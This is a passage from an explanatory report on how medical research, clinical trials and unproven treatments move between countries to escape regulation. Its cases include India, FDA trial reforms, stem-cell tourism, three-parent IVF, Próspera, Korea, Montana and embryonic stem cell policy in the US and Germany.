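India's regulator approved about 500 trials in 2010, about 260 in 2012 and just over 100 in 2013. The new rules probably contributed to the fall in 2013, since the US National Institutes of Health put about 40 trials in India on hold because of them. But approvals had already nearly halved before the rules. A parliamentary committee had severely criticised the regulator in 2012, and the court case had made officials cautious. Sponsors may have been avoiding delay and uncertainty as much as the cost of compensation.

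India then loosened its rules in stages. Between 2014 and 2016 it narrowed the duty to compensate, limited filming to vulnerable participants in certain trials and dropped a cap of three trials per researcher. New rules in 2019 gave the regulator 90 working days to decide on most trials and 30 for drugs discovered in India. If the regulator missed the 30-day deadline, the sponsor could treat the trial as approved. The government kept compensation for injuries and the registration of ethics committees.

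This was a partial rollback, and officials made it plain that they wanted the trials back. But the 2019 rules were also clearer than the ones they replaced, and some of the 2013 requirements had been hard to justify. For example, sponsors had to pay whenever an experimental drug failed to work, which penalised them for an ordinary result of honest research.

### Competing for first trials

In June 2026 HHS announced a programme to speed up Phase 1 trials. Officials told reporters they wanted companies to run these trials in the United States instead of in faster places such as China and Australia, Fierce Biotech reported. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), which sets out the plan, says that China overtook the United States in its share of the world's Phase 1 trials in 2021. By 2024 China had 39% of all newly registered trials.

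As with Bitcoin mining, a falling share of trials doesn't prove that any moved abroad. Chinese companies have developed many more drugs of their own and usually test them at home first, which lowers the American share even if no American sponsor moves. Better evidence of a move is that American companies take early trials to Australia, where they can start quickly.

American law explains only part of the delay. The FDA's 30-day review of an IND is comparable to the reviews in China and Australia, according to HHS. But before that, an average of 380 days pass between a sponsor's request for a first meeting with the FDA and its application. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) quotes the then FDA commissioner as putting the figure for China at 220 days. HHS attributes much of the American delay to unclear requirements, which lead sponsors to run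 studies the FDA doesn't need. Ethics reviews and contract negotiations with hospitals can add as many as 13 months.

The FDA is therefore asking for less evidence before a first trial, or explaining that it needs less than sponsors thought. A company may need to show only that its drug stays stable for the length of the trial, and can leave a full shelf-life study until later. Some drugs may need safety tests in one animal species instead of two. The agency began issuing draft guidance on animal tests for certain drugs in December 2025. It says these changes together could save sponsors 6 to 12 months.

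The FDA also opened applications in September 2026 for a pilot in which research institutions help sponsors prepare their INDs and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) named China and Australia as the faster competitors. The pilot will start with only eight to ten pairs of sponsors and institutions, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*.

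This counts as rollback only if the dropped studies protected someone. The pilot leaves the legal standards for allowing a trial unchanged, as National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* notes, and the FDA can still put a trial on hold. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that Australian trials start sooner and cost less while preserving safety. If so, the United States could drop some requirements at little risk. The FDA had other reasons to cut animal testing, including animal welfare and doubts about how well animals predict effects in people. So far the agency has slightly eased what it expects in practice, and competition from abroad is one of the stated reasons. Nobody can yet tell whether the change has made trials more dangerous.

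Officials also want to reward sponsors for running early trials in the United States. BioSpace's *FDA Eyes Higher User Fees for Companies Holding Phase I Studies Abroad* reported that in November 2025 the FDA proposed higher fees for companies that ran no Phase 1 trials in the country. By August 2026 the plan was instead to halve the application fee if a company includes data from at least one early trial anchored in the United States after 1 October 2027, according to Axios' *Trump administration puts "America First" twist on drug reviews* (2026). The FDA told industry representatives that it expected to require such trials to start in the United States.

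The discount alone is unlikely to bring many trials home. It would be worth about $2.3 million, but a company would get it only when it applied to sell the drug, usually years after Phase 1. If one drug in ten reaches that stage, the discount's expected value when the trial starts is about $230,000. A small company that spends $3 million on an early trial in Australia and qualifies for the full 43.5% rebate gets back about $1.3 million, whether or not the drug succeeds.

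Some members of Congress want to use the power to refuse data more aggressively. House appropriators have floated a ban on using data generated in China to support an IND, according to the BioSpace opinion article *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs*. In their report, the appropriators also told the FDA to reduce its IND requirements and study a notification scheme like Australia's. The ban would exclude data from even a well-run Chinese trial that FDA inspectors had checked, but a sponsor could still run its first trial in Australia.

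## Patients who travel for treatments barred at home

The FDA can refuse a trial's results because the company eventually has to bring its drug to the American market, but a clinic that treats visitors abroad never has to bring a product into the country. When an American citizen flies to Tijuana for an injection of cells, she comes home with the treatment already in her body. Customs officers have no product to stop, and they can't refuse entry to a citizen.

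In the earlier formula, V, the value of American customers to the clinic, may be large. But p, the chance of losing them, is close to zero unless the United States stops its own residents from travelling. The clinic escapes the rule and keeps its American customers, who pay for the flights. Europe has the same problem. EuroStemCell's *Stem Cell Tourism* notes that EU rules can do little about treatments offered outside the EU's jurisdiction.

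### How an offshore clinic works

Stem cells can develop into other kinds of cell. Doctors have long used the blood-forming kind to treat leukaemia, but many clinics sell stem cell injections for conditions where nobody has shown that the injections work. *Unproven stem cell-based interventions & physicians’ professional obligations*, a study of Canadian medical regulators, lists autism, spinal cord injury, multiple sclerosis and ageing among these conditions.

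Clinics usually find their customers online. Endocrine News describes a family who hoped to take their blind daughter to Asia for stem cells and had been told that the treatment would work only if they hurried. Some clinics cite poorly designed trials, published in journals with weak peer review, to make their treatments look established.

Clinics typically take bone marrow or fat from the patient, process it and inject the cells into a vein, a joint or the fluid around the spine. Others say they use cells from umbilical cords or fetuses. *Multiorgan failure with fatal outcome after stem cell tourism*, a report on a patient who died after an unproven treatment, warns that it is hard to know what a clinic has injected.

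If something goes wrong after the patient flies home, a local hospital has to treat them, often without reliable records. To sue the clinic, the patient has to find a court with authority over it and prove that its care fell below an accepted standard, which may not exist for a new treatment.

Some of the documented injuries are severe. *Enduring Neuroprotective Effect of Subacute Neural Stem Cell Transplantation After Penetrating TBI*, a paper on brain injury, lists a patient with a rare inherited disease who developed a tumour after three rounds of fetal cell treatment at a Moscow hospital. In 2016 doctors in Boston described an American stroke patient who had visited clinics in China, Argentina and Mexico. A growth in his spine consisted mostly of someone else's cells, which is unusually clear evidence that the treatment caused the harm. In 2024 American health officials reported hard-to-treat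 bacterial infections in three people who had received stem cells in Mexico.

Case reports show that these injuries happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people the clinics treat. Even the number of clinics is uncertain. Endocrine News puts it at 700 to 1,000 worldwide, which is almost certainly too low now, since *The American stem cell sell in 2021*, by the bioethicist Leigh Turner, reports 2,754 in the United States alone.

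Turner's count also shows that much of the trade never went offshore. Bostonia, Boston University's magazine, reported that a worldwide survey of these businesses found them concentrated in developed economies. Patients in the United States have suffered similar injuries. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harms Linked to Unapproved Stem Cell Interventions Highlight Need for Greater FDA Enforcement* (2021) describes a Las Vegas company whose product seriously harmed several patients in Nebraska. A patient may therefore fly abroad mainly for a lower price or a treatment that local clinics don't offer, rather than because of a ban at home.

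### Germany closes a clinic

The XCell-Center, a private company in Germany, treated patients from many countries. According to EuroStemCell's *Stem cell tourism*, a ten-year-old boy from Azerbaijan suffered severe bleeding in 2010 after the clinic injected stem cells into his brain. An 18-month-old child from Italy died of complications from a similar procedure. After an investigation, German regulators were able to close the clinic.

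The authorities in Azerbaijan and Italy could not have closed the clinic, because it was in Germany. They depended on Germany having a capable regulator and being willing to use it. Even there, the clinic closed only after a child had died.

A clinic forced to stop treatments in one country can also move to another. *Unproven stem cell-based interventions marketed as treatments in Panama*, a 2026 paper, traces a business called the Institute for Cellular Medicine through India, Mexico and Costa Rica to Panama. Costa Rica's health ministry had ordered it to stop its stem-cell treatments in 2010. Panama later adopted a decree on such treatments, but companies there still market unproven ones.

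### An embryo made in New York

The United States had more influence over a fertility doctor who did part of his work there. John Zhang, who runs a clinic in New York, used mitochondrial replacement to help a Jordanian couple whose earlier children had severe genetic disorders. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Zhang moved the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor egg with healthy mitochondria, so the baby, born in 2016, had DNA from three people.

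Zhang's team transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico, where, he said, "there are no rules". BioEdge's *Baby born from three parent technique* also reports the remark. He could not legally do the whole procedure in the United States. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from spending money to accept applications for trials involving genetically modified embryos of this kind.

But Zhang had made the embryo in New York. In an August 2017 letter, the FDA (2017) classed it as both a drug and a biological product, and said he had exported it without qualifying for any exemption. Zhang had told the agency in 2016 that he would not use the technique in the United States again without permission, even to support procedures abroad. The FDA objected that his companies were still advertising the technique, including as a treatment for age-related infertility.

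Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go* reports that Zhang took down the website of Darwin Life, his company for selling the technique, and said he would comply. The letter imposed no penalty and came more than a year after the birth. It probably worked because Zhang had an American practice to protect. American regulators could contain the procedure in Mexico because it needed an embryo from New York. The export rule does not apply to a doctor who makes and implants the embryo in the same country.

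Other clinics now sell mitochondrial replacement therapy (MRT) to patients from abroad. UA.News' *Older women offered experimental MRT* summarises an investigation by STAT, an American health news site, which reported that a British couple who wanted a second child paid an American company tens of thousands of dollars for access to the procedure abroad, and that patients travelled to a clinic in Albania. Britain allows the technique at only one centre, and only to prevent mitochondrial disease. A clinic in Kyiv offers a package from $7,400, according to *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese newspaper, in its account of a 2026 investigation by *Nature*.

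The evidence that it treats infertility is very weak. The same account describes a 2023 study with 25 participants and no control group. Three of the six women under 36 had babies, as did three of the 19 aged 36 to 39. In a 2019 study, also without a control group, one of 30 participants gave birth.

The procedure may not reliably prevent disease either. MIT Technology Review's *Three-parent baby technique could create babies at risk of severe disease* (2023) reported on two babies whose mothers' mitochondrial DNA had made up less than 1% of the total in the embryo. That share later rose to about 50% in one child and 72% in the other. Neither mother carried a mitochondrial disease, so the rise was not expected to make the children ill. In a family that did carry one, a similar rise could cause the child to inherit the disease the procedure was meant to prevent.

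### Gene therapy in Próspera

Some companies look for a place that lets them choose their own rules. Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, created under a 2013 law that let such zones write much of their own regulation. A business there can adopt the rules of an approved foreign country or propose its own, and must carry insurance.

Minicircle, a small American start-up, used the zone to sell a gene therapy that makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein involved in muscle growth. Bloomberg Law's *Medical Tourists Go to Honduras for a Supposed Fountain of Youth* (2023) describes customers flying in for the injection. No large controlled trial has shown that the therapy slows ageing. American customers could buy it without waiting for the FDA to judge the evidence.

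In April 2022 the Honduran Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law that allowed Próspera and similar zones, after years of complaints that they undermined national sovereignty. The company that runs Próspera responded by filing an arbitration claim for nearly $11 billion, arguing that Honduras had promised investors decades of legal stability. In September 2024 the country's Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional. Próspera kept operating and disputed the ruling's effect on it.

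A company that moves to such a host swaps a strict rule for one that may disappear at the next election. This raises M in the formula, because the company may have fewer years to spread its moving costs over. A $10 million laboratory costs $1 million a year if it operates for ten years, but $5 million a year if the host closes it after two. A small clinic has less to lose, since it can move its equipment elsewhere. The zone's operator can't move its buildings, so it needed the protection of an investment treaty.

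### Korean patients in Japan

South Korea is the best test of whether patients who travel can cause a rollback of regulation at home. It regulated lab-grown stem cells as a medicine that needed approval, so few clinics could offer them. Korean companies sent customers to Japan and China. In 2010 a 73-year-old Korean man died of a blood clot in the lung after a stem-cell treatment at a clinic in Kyoto, although nobody proved that the cells caused the clot.

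At the time, Japan had almost no specific rules for such clinics. Its Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine, which took effect in November 2014, sorted treatments into three classes by risk. A clinic must now submit its plan to a government-certified committee and then to the health ministry, which has its own experts review the riskiest class. It can charge patients without first proving in a trial that the treatment works. The law tightened Japan's rules but also gave clinics an official route that Korean clinics didn't have.

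Korea's law on regenerative medicine, in force since August 2020, allowed these treatments only in research on rare or incurable diseases, and clinics couldn't charge for them, according to Asia Business Daily. Patients kept flying to Japan. BizHanKook's *Zero Treatment Plans Approved After 'Permitting' Advanced Regenerative Medicine* estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 Koreans a year went abroad for treatment and spent about 10 million won each. Its total of 200 billion won (roughly $140 million) assumes the higher number of patients. Another Asia Business Daily report puts the number of travellers at about 30,000, so these figures are rough.

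Korea's National Assembly amended the law on 1 February 2024 to let clinics offer approved treatments to paying patients, and the new system began on 21 February 2025, as Asia Business Daily's *A New Path Opens to Overcome Rare and Intractable Diseases* reports. A central argument for the change was that patients were spending money abroad. Doctors who wanted reform said this was because Korea had made its rules too strict after the cloning researcher Hwang Woo-suk was found in 2005 to have faked his results.

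Industry also stood to gain. The day after the vote, NKMAX, a Korean cell-therapy company, said it would speed up its plans to sell treatments in Korea. Companies like it would have wanted the change even if no patients had gone to Japan, but the patients who went gave them a persuasive argument for it.

The amendment loosened the rules less than its supporters had hoped. Clinics still needed approval for each treatment plan, and BizHanKook reported that the authorities had approved none after the law took effect. In 2026 the health ministry eased its review guidelines. It listed 82 example conditions that could qualify and, in principle, stopped requiring research it classed as low or medium risk to provide the same level of laboratory and animal data as high-risk research. It also began to accept verified results from abroad as grounds for offering a treatment in Korea. Asia Business Daily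 presented these steps as a way to spare patients a trip abroad.

Korea has also tried to make the trips harder to sell. The ministry said companies running stem-cell programmes in Japan for Korean customers might be breaking medical law, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bio Companies Offering 'Stem Cell Treatment in Japan' May Be Acting Illegally*. The ministry can act against a company that recruits patients in Seoul even though it can't inspect a clinic in Fukuoka.

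Travel abroad very probably contributed to this partial rollback. Japan, meanwhile, amended its law in June 2024 to add on-site inspections and grounds for disqualifying review committees. The two countries' standards moved closer together, much as those of ship registers did in DeSombre's race to the middle.

### Florida and Montana

Two American states loosened their own rules in 2025, but there is weaker evidence that they did so because patients were going abroad. Florida's law lets doctors treat orthopaedic conditions, wounds and pain with stem-cell therapies that the FDA hasn't approved. Doctors must include a notice in their advertisements and get signed consent. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 and the House 112–0, and it took effect on 1 July 2025 (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/SB 1768*, 2025).

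The opening findings of the Florida Senate's *SB 1768* (2025), as filed, stress the potential of stem-cell therapies and the need to control where the cells come from. Neither reason concerns patients who leave the country. Florida already had hundreds of stem-cell clinics, and in 2019 the FDA won a court order against one Florida company after several women lost their sight following injections at its clinic. The law looks more like support for a local industry in conflict with the federal government than an attempt to bring patients home.

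Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) creates licensed "experimental treatment centers", which may sell drugs that have completed only a Phase 1 trial. A centre pays $10,000 to apply for a licence and must spend 2% of its yearly profit on free treatment or insurance subsidies for Montana residents. The act contains no rationale for the change. But according to White's *Morals in medicine* (2025), Ed Buttrey, who presented the bill in the House, argued that it would let Montanans get care within the United States instead of being forced to travel elsewhere.

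Other supporters wanted to attract patients. Dylan Livingston, the head of a group that campaigns for longer lifespans, told legislators that Montana could become the country's "premier hub for medical tourism". Opponents used the phrase as an insult in the House debate. Tom Millett, a Republican, objected that companies would bring in their own doctors and patients, and Melody Cunningham, a Democrat who had worked in cancer research, had "grave safety concerns". The House voted the bill down, then revived it and passed it by one vote.

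The campaign behind Montana's 2025 bill began before the argument about travel. Montana passed its first "right to try" law in 2015, for terminally ill patients, and Congress passed a federal one in 2018. *Montana’s Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase* recounts that the state opened its law to all patients in 2023, with backing from longevity groups. Marginal Revolution's *Montana Bucks the FDA, Establishes Biotech and Longevity Hub* (2025) names libertarians and the life-extension movement as supporters of the 2025 bill. The bill's text fits that account. It requires the consent form to explain the approved alternatives for a patient's "desired health outcomes" as well as for a disease, so a healthy person who wants to live longer can qualify.

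Montana was therefore competing to become a host at least as much as it was trying to keep its own patients at home. The founder of Minicircle, which operates offshore, said he was "looking into" Montana, and some of the clinicians interested in opening there already had clinics abroad, according to Slashdot's *First US Hub For Experimental Medical Treatments Is Coming*, which reposted an MIT Technology Review article.

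The federal rules haven't changed, so neither state's law is a rollback by the United States. *Could States Create Their Own Pathways to Access Experimental Treatments* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Goodwin, says Montana may be testing the limits of the FDA's role. The state finished its rules in the summer of 2026. Hamzelou reports in *Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* (2026) that a company can now pay $12,500 to have a review board consider a drug it has tested on as few as ten healthy people. She expects the first clinic to open around the end of 2026. Unlike a clinic on Roatán, it will be within reach of the FDA's inspectors and the federal courts.

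## Limits on embryo research and scientists who worked abroad

Scientists can also go abroad to escape a rule, but most depend on an employer, a laboratory and public grants. Governments therefore have more influence over them than over a patient who travels abroad for treatment. The United States and Germany both used that influence to limit research on human embryonic stem cells, the United States by withholding money and Germany by making some of the research a crime.

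Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. The work is controversial because researchers destroy an embryo two to four days old to get the cells (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012, *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*). James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The cells keep dividing in a dish, and the descendants of one embryo's cells are called a line. A laboratory can send samples of a line to colleagues around the world, so a single embryo can supply many experiments.

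### What the American policy limited

Since the mid-1990s Congress had barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, so Thomson's team used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, agreed to fund work on stem cell lines that other people had made privately. The new Bush administration suspended that plan. On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced that federal money could pay for embryonic stem cell research only on lines that already existed.

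Scientists with other money could still make and study new lines, because the policy did not ban any research. But the approved lines were a poor substitute, according to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006). Bush had said there were more than 60, but five years later only 21 were approved. Scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments.

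The easiest way around the policy was to stay in the United States and find another funder. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimate in *Growing Stem Cells* that private funding roughly matched federal funding in the years after the announcement. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. A scientist with both federal and private funding had to keep the work on newer lines in a separate laboratory, which a rich university could afford more easily than a poor one.

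Some states also offered money. In November 2004, 59% of California's voters approved Proposition 71, which promised $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. A study commissioned by its supporters predicted at least $6.4 billion in direct economic benefits for the state. Lawsuits delayed the money, and New Jersey became the first state to pay out research grants, in December 2005.

Scientists could also leave the restricted part of the work to a partner in a country with looser rules, such as Britain or Israel, or take the most drastic option and emigrate.

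### How far American research fell behind

In *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) searched for every paper published between November 1998 and the end of 2004 that used or derived human embryonic stem cells, and found 132. They report journal rankings for 108 papers from 2002 to 2004. American teams produced 32 of these, foreign teams 53, and teams with both American and foreign members 23. Owen-Smith and McCormick warned that the United States was falling behind.

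The rest of the world might have published more than one country even without the policy, so their count doesn't show that the policy caused the gap. A shortage of new lines can't explain most of the gap, because only 19 of the 132 papers used or derived lines that the NIH hadn't approved. Even if foreign teams wrote all 19, the other 34 of their 53 papers relied on cells that Americans could study with federal money.

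Furman and colleagues made a better comparison by counting how many papers cited 16 founding papers in stem-cell research each year, separating American authors from foreign ones. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Research on it also took off in 1998 but faced no special restrictions. For example, if RNA interference output doubled both in the United States and abroad, while stem-cell output doubled abroad but stayed level in the United States, American stem-cell research would be at half its expected level.

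By this measure, American output was 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003 and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. Output was already 51% below the expected level in 2001, which is the largest problem with blaming the policy. Bush announced the policy in August of that year, and papers usually appear six months to a year after a project starts. Much of the 2001 shortfall probably came from uncertainty about what the new president would do.

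The recovery was uneven. Researchers at the top 25 American universities almost caught up after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Papers with only American authors fell the most. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001, but the policy had no apparent effect on them after that. State money arrived too late to start the recovery, so private donors and foreign partners are the more likely explanation.

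By contrast, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers and found that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. The table gives each country's share of papers in the field and in two related fields. They call countries with looser rules "flexible" and those with stricter rules "constrained". A paper by authors from several countries counts once for each country.

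| | Embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Germany | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| All flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| All constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers, about 2%, appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. The American share for the whole period therefore provides almost no evidence about 2001 to 2003, when Furman and colleagues found the largest shortfall. American research probably fell behind for a few years and then caught up. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also found no relative American decline in the later years.

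State money may have mattered more in that later period. Output rose sharply from about 2007 in states that had funded the research early and fell in states that never funded it. California eventually produced 30% of American papers.

The effect was clearer in the work the policy excluded from support. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) separated papers on making new stem cell lines from papers on using them, and found that the United States lost much of its strength in making them. Vakili and colleagues describe this loss as small, at about 6% relative to overall American performance, in work that made up less than a tenth of the field. But countries with looser rules made more new lines, often with American partners.

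That part of the story is leakage, because scientists abroad continued to destroy embryos. However, American scientists could also legally destroy embryos at home with private money. The policy worked if Bush's aim was to keep taxpayers from paying for the destruction.

### Job offers and actual departures

Roger Pedersen, the best-known scientist to leave, moved from the University of California, San Francisco, to Cambridge in 2001. Infection Control Today, a trade publication, reported that he found American politics too unstable for this kind of work and spoke of a "brain drain". He decided to go before Bush announced the policy, so he was responding to the risk of a stricter rule.

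To find out whether others might follow, Levine surveyed stem-cell scientists and researchers in less controversial fields. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes his results for scientists who ran their own laboratories. Those in stem-cell research were 1.6 times as likely as the others to have received a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12% had offers both at home and abroad.

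A job offer doesn't mean that a scientist moved, and scientists in a fashionable field get more offers whatever the rules are. Many of these offers would have kept the scientist in the country. California accounted for nearly 34% of the offers to stem-cell scientists of all ranks, compared with 11% of the offers to other researchers. According to Owen-Smith and McCormick, 32 American institutions published their first papers in the field in 2003 and 2004. A few prominent departures are therefore poor evidence of what happened in the field as a whole.

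Scientists preferred countries with looser rules, but *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that, among American researchers, China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora. Language, family and a partner's job all raise M, the cost of moving, and can easily matter more to a scientist than a funding rule.

The departures still became a political argument. In 2006, Congress passed a bill to loosen the policy, but Bush vetoed it. When President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009, he said that some of the country's best scientists were leaving for countries that would support their work. Foreign competition was probably not the main reason for this rollback. Obama had promised it during his campaign, and patients' groups wanted new treatments. The older ban on using federal money to destroy embryos stayed in place.

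### Germany's threat of prosecution

Germany's Embryo Protection Act, in force since 1991, made it a crime to produce embryonic stem cells but did not mention importing them. In 2000 Oliver Brüstle, a German researcher, applied for public money to work with imported cells. His application led to a long national argument, which Taupitz, a German law professor, recounts in *The German Stem Cell Act*.

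The resulting law of 2002 was a compromise. It generally banned the import and use of embryonic stem cells but allowed approved research projects to use cell lines made before 1 January 2002. The lines had to come from embryos left over from fertility treatment and donated without payment. Anyone who imported or used cells without approval faced up to three years in prison or a fine.

Parliament chose a date in the past so that German demand wouldn't lead anyone abroad to destroy an embryo. Taupitz doubts that the date protected many embryos. Laboratories worldwide wanted the cells, and they could multiply an existing line instead of making another for a German customer.

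Scientists in Germany could also face criminal liability for taking part in work abroad. Suppose a biologist in Bonn plans an experiment with a colleague in Edinburgh, who carries it out on a line made in 2004. The experiment is legal in Britain, but under German criminal law, a person who contributes from Germany to an act abroad can be liable even if the act is legal there. If the two share the work closely enough, the biologist in Bonn can be responsible for all of it. Stricter rules applied to public officials, who included many university staff.

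Lawyers disagreed about whether the 2002 law covered the use of cells outside Germany, and scientists couldn't be sure how a court would decide. The rule on making new cell lines was clearer, because the Embryo Protection Act made it a crime to help with that work from Germany.

Liability depended only partly on nationality and mostly on where scientists worked or whether they held a public post. German law generally covers what ordinary citizens do abroad only if it is also a crime there. A German who resigned and took a job in Edinburgh could therefore work on new stem cell lines with much less legal risk than one who stayed in Bonn and advised by email. Stafford reported in *Stem cell collaboration illegal* that emigration might be the only legal option for German scientists who wanted to make new lines. The law discouraged collaboration, but it also gave the most determined scientists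 a reason to leave Germany permanently.

### Isolation and the 2008 amendment

The threat affected collaboration even among scientists who had no plans to break the law. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reported fears in two EU-funded projects that a German scientist who led part of the work could face legal action at home. German and Italian researchers were unsure whether they could use national or university money to attend one project's summer school. DRZE's *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany* says German scientists could rarely use EU money for stem-cell research.

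In 2006 the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of academic research, said it knew of scientists who had left the field or avoided it. The publication figures fit this account. Germany produced 4% of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells, about half its share in the two related fields. German scientists co-wrote 8% of the American papers on embryonic stem cells that had foreign co-authors, compared with 12% of such papers on other stem cells. But Japan's share of the world's embryonic stem cell papers was even further below its usual level, so limits on research at home can probably cause much of such a gap even without any threat over work abroad.

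The cut-off date also became more restrictive as the permitted lines aged. They had grown on animal cells, and some had developed genetic changes, which made them unsuitable for treating patients. Many came with contracts that gave their producers a share in any results. Newer lines were available without those conditions, but German scientists couldn't use them.

On 11 April 2008 the German parliament voted 346 to 228 to move the cut-off date to 1 May 2007. It also limited the Stem Cell Act and its penalties to cells located in Germany. The biologist in Bonn could now plan the experiment in Edinburgh without breaking the Act, even if the line was too new to import. It was still a crime for someone in Germany to help make a new line abroad, because parliament did not change the Embryo Protection Act.

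Moving the date partly rolled back the law, and foreign competition contributed to the change. EuroStemCell's *Regulation of stem cell research in Germany* attributes the change to pressure from scientists. The industry body BIO Deutschland had asked for both the later date and the limit to Germany. *Germany liberalises law on stem cell research* (Stafford, 2008) reports that researchers expected the change to help them compete and collaborate internationally.

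But hardly anyone argued that a German activity had moved abroad and needed to come back. German scientists had been cut off from work that foreigners were doing anyway, partly because Germany had tried to control what its scientists did abroad. Parliament also had reasons to act that were unrelated to competition, because the permitted lines were deteriorating and the criminal rule was unclear. Taupitz thinks that limiting the rule to cells in Germany matched what parliament had meant in 2002, in which case the change clarified parliament's position rather than retreating from it.

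Parliament rejected a bill that would have abolished the cut-off date and the criminal penalty. Instead, it chose a new cut-off date that had already passed and fell shortly before a parliamentary hearing on the reform, so that nobody could have created a stem cell line in the hope that Germany would soon accept it.

### Monkey research in China

Some scientists have moved controversial animal research to China. In 2021 a team led by Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, a Spanish biologist then at the Salk Institute in California, and Ji Weizhi, of Kunming University of Science and Technology, reported that it had injected human stem cells into 132 monkey embryos. Three embryos were still alive 19 days after fertilisation. The team didn't transfer any embryos to a womb. It wanted to learn how human cells behave inside another species, partly because it hoped to grow organs for transplant.

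Estrella Núñez, a Spanish member of the team, had told the newspaper *El País* in 2019 that they did the work in China to avoid legal problems, which is unusually direct evidence that rules caused a move. In the United States, the NIH had refused since 2009 to fund experiments that put human stem cells into monkey embryos at this early stage, though private funders still could. But the team also had a scientific reason to go to Kunming, because Ji's laboratory was one of the few that could keep monkey embryos alive outside the womb for so long.

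Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, left Germany after a long conflict over his experiments on monkeys' brains. Animal-rights activists secretly filmed in his laboratory, and German television broadcast the footage in 2014. Prosecutors later accused him of letting sick animals suffer too long, and the Max Planck Society restricted his work with animals. The case ended in 2018 without a conviction. In 2020 he announced he would help run a new primate research centre in Shanghai. He said the authorities and the public in China accepted such research much more readily than those in Europe.

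German law had not banned his experiments, so differences between German and Chinese law only partly explain his move. He was also escaping hostility and the risk of another prosecution. China also attracted primate researchers with money and animals. *Nature* reported in 2016 that a monkey cost about $1,500 there and about $6,000 in the United States. China had for years supplied more than half of the laboratory monkeys imported by the United States, but it stopped exporting them in 2020, so scientists who wanted Chinese monkeys had to work with them in China.

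## Research money sent abroad and gain-of-function studies

A scientist can have an experiment done in another country without moving there, by paying a foreign laboratory out of her government grant. The grant's conditions are supposed to apply to that laboratory too, which makes this a good test of whether governments can regulate research abroad through the funding they provide. The most disputed case involves EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied diseases spreading from animals to people, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

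In its broadest sense, gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. Altering bacteria to produce insulin would qualify. Policymakers worry about a much smaller group of studies, those that could make a germ spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. Supporters hope such studies will help scientists design vaccines and predict how viruses evolve. Opponents fear that an accident could start an epidemic.

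### How a grant reaches a foreign laboratory

Suppose the NIH gives a university in Ohio $500,000 a year to study malaria, and the university passes $80,000 of it to a laboratory in Ghana. This second payment is called a subaward. The university's contract with the laboratory must include the relevant NIH conditions, and the laboratory sends its results and accounts to the university. The university then sends the NIH a yearly progress report and enters the subaward in a public federal database. NIH (2025) acknowledged that some grant recipients don't report their subawards accurately.

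*NIH Reminds Researchers of Foreign Component Disclosure Requirements* (Neely, 2026) says researchers also have to tell the NIH about foreign work when they apply for funding, in their yearly reports and when they publish. The requirement can apply even if no money leaves the country. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NIH Foreign Component Guidance* tells staff to get the NIH's approval before they begin foreign work.

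Under this arrangement, the NIH has no contract with the laboratory in Ghana. If the laboratory refuses to hand over its notebooks, the NIH can punish the university in Ohio and cut off the funding, but it can't easily get the notebooks.

### Whether the 2014 pause sent work to Wuhan

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for studies that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air among mammals. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The White House also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted 10 of them.

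Some critics claim that this pause pushed the research to Wuhan. The sequence of events doesn't fit that claim well.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | EcoHealth's NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses begins, with a subaward to Wuhan |
| October 2014 | The White House announces the funding pause |
| July 2016 | The NIH decides that EcoHealth's planned work falls outside the pause |
| December 2017 | The NIH lifts the pause, and a new review system replaces it |
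| March 2018 | EcoHealth and its partners ask DARPA, the US defence research agency, for $14 million; DARPA later rejects the proposal |
| April 2020 | The NIH terminates the grant, then reinstates it in July but suspends the work |
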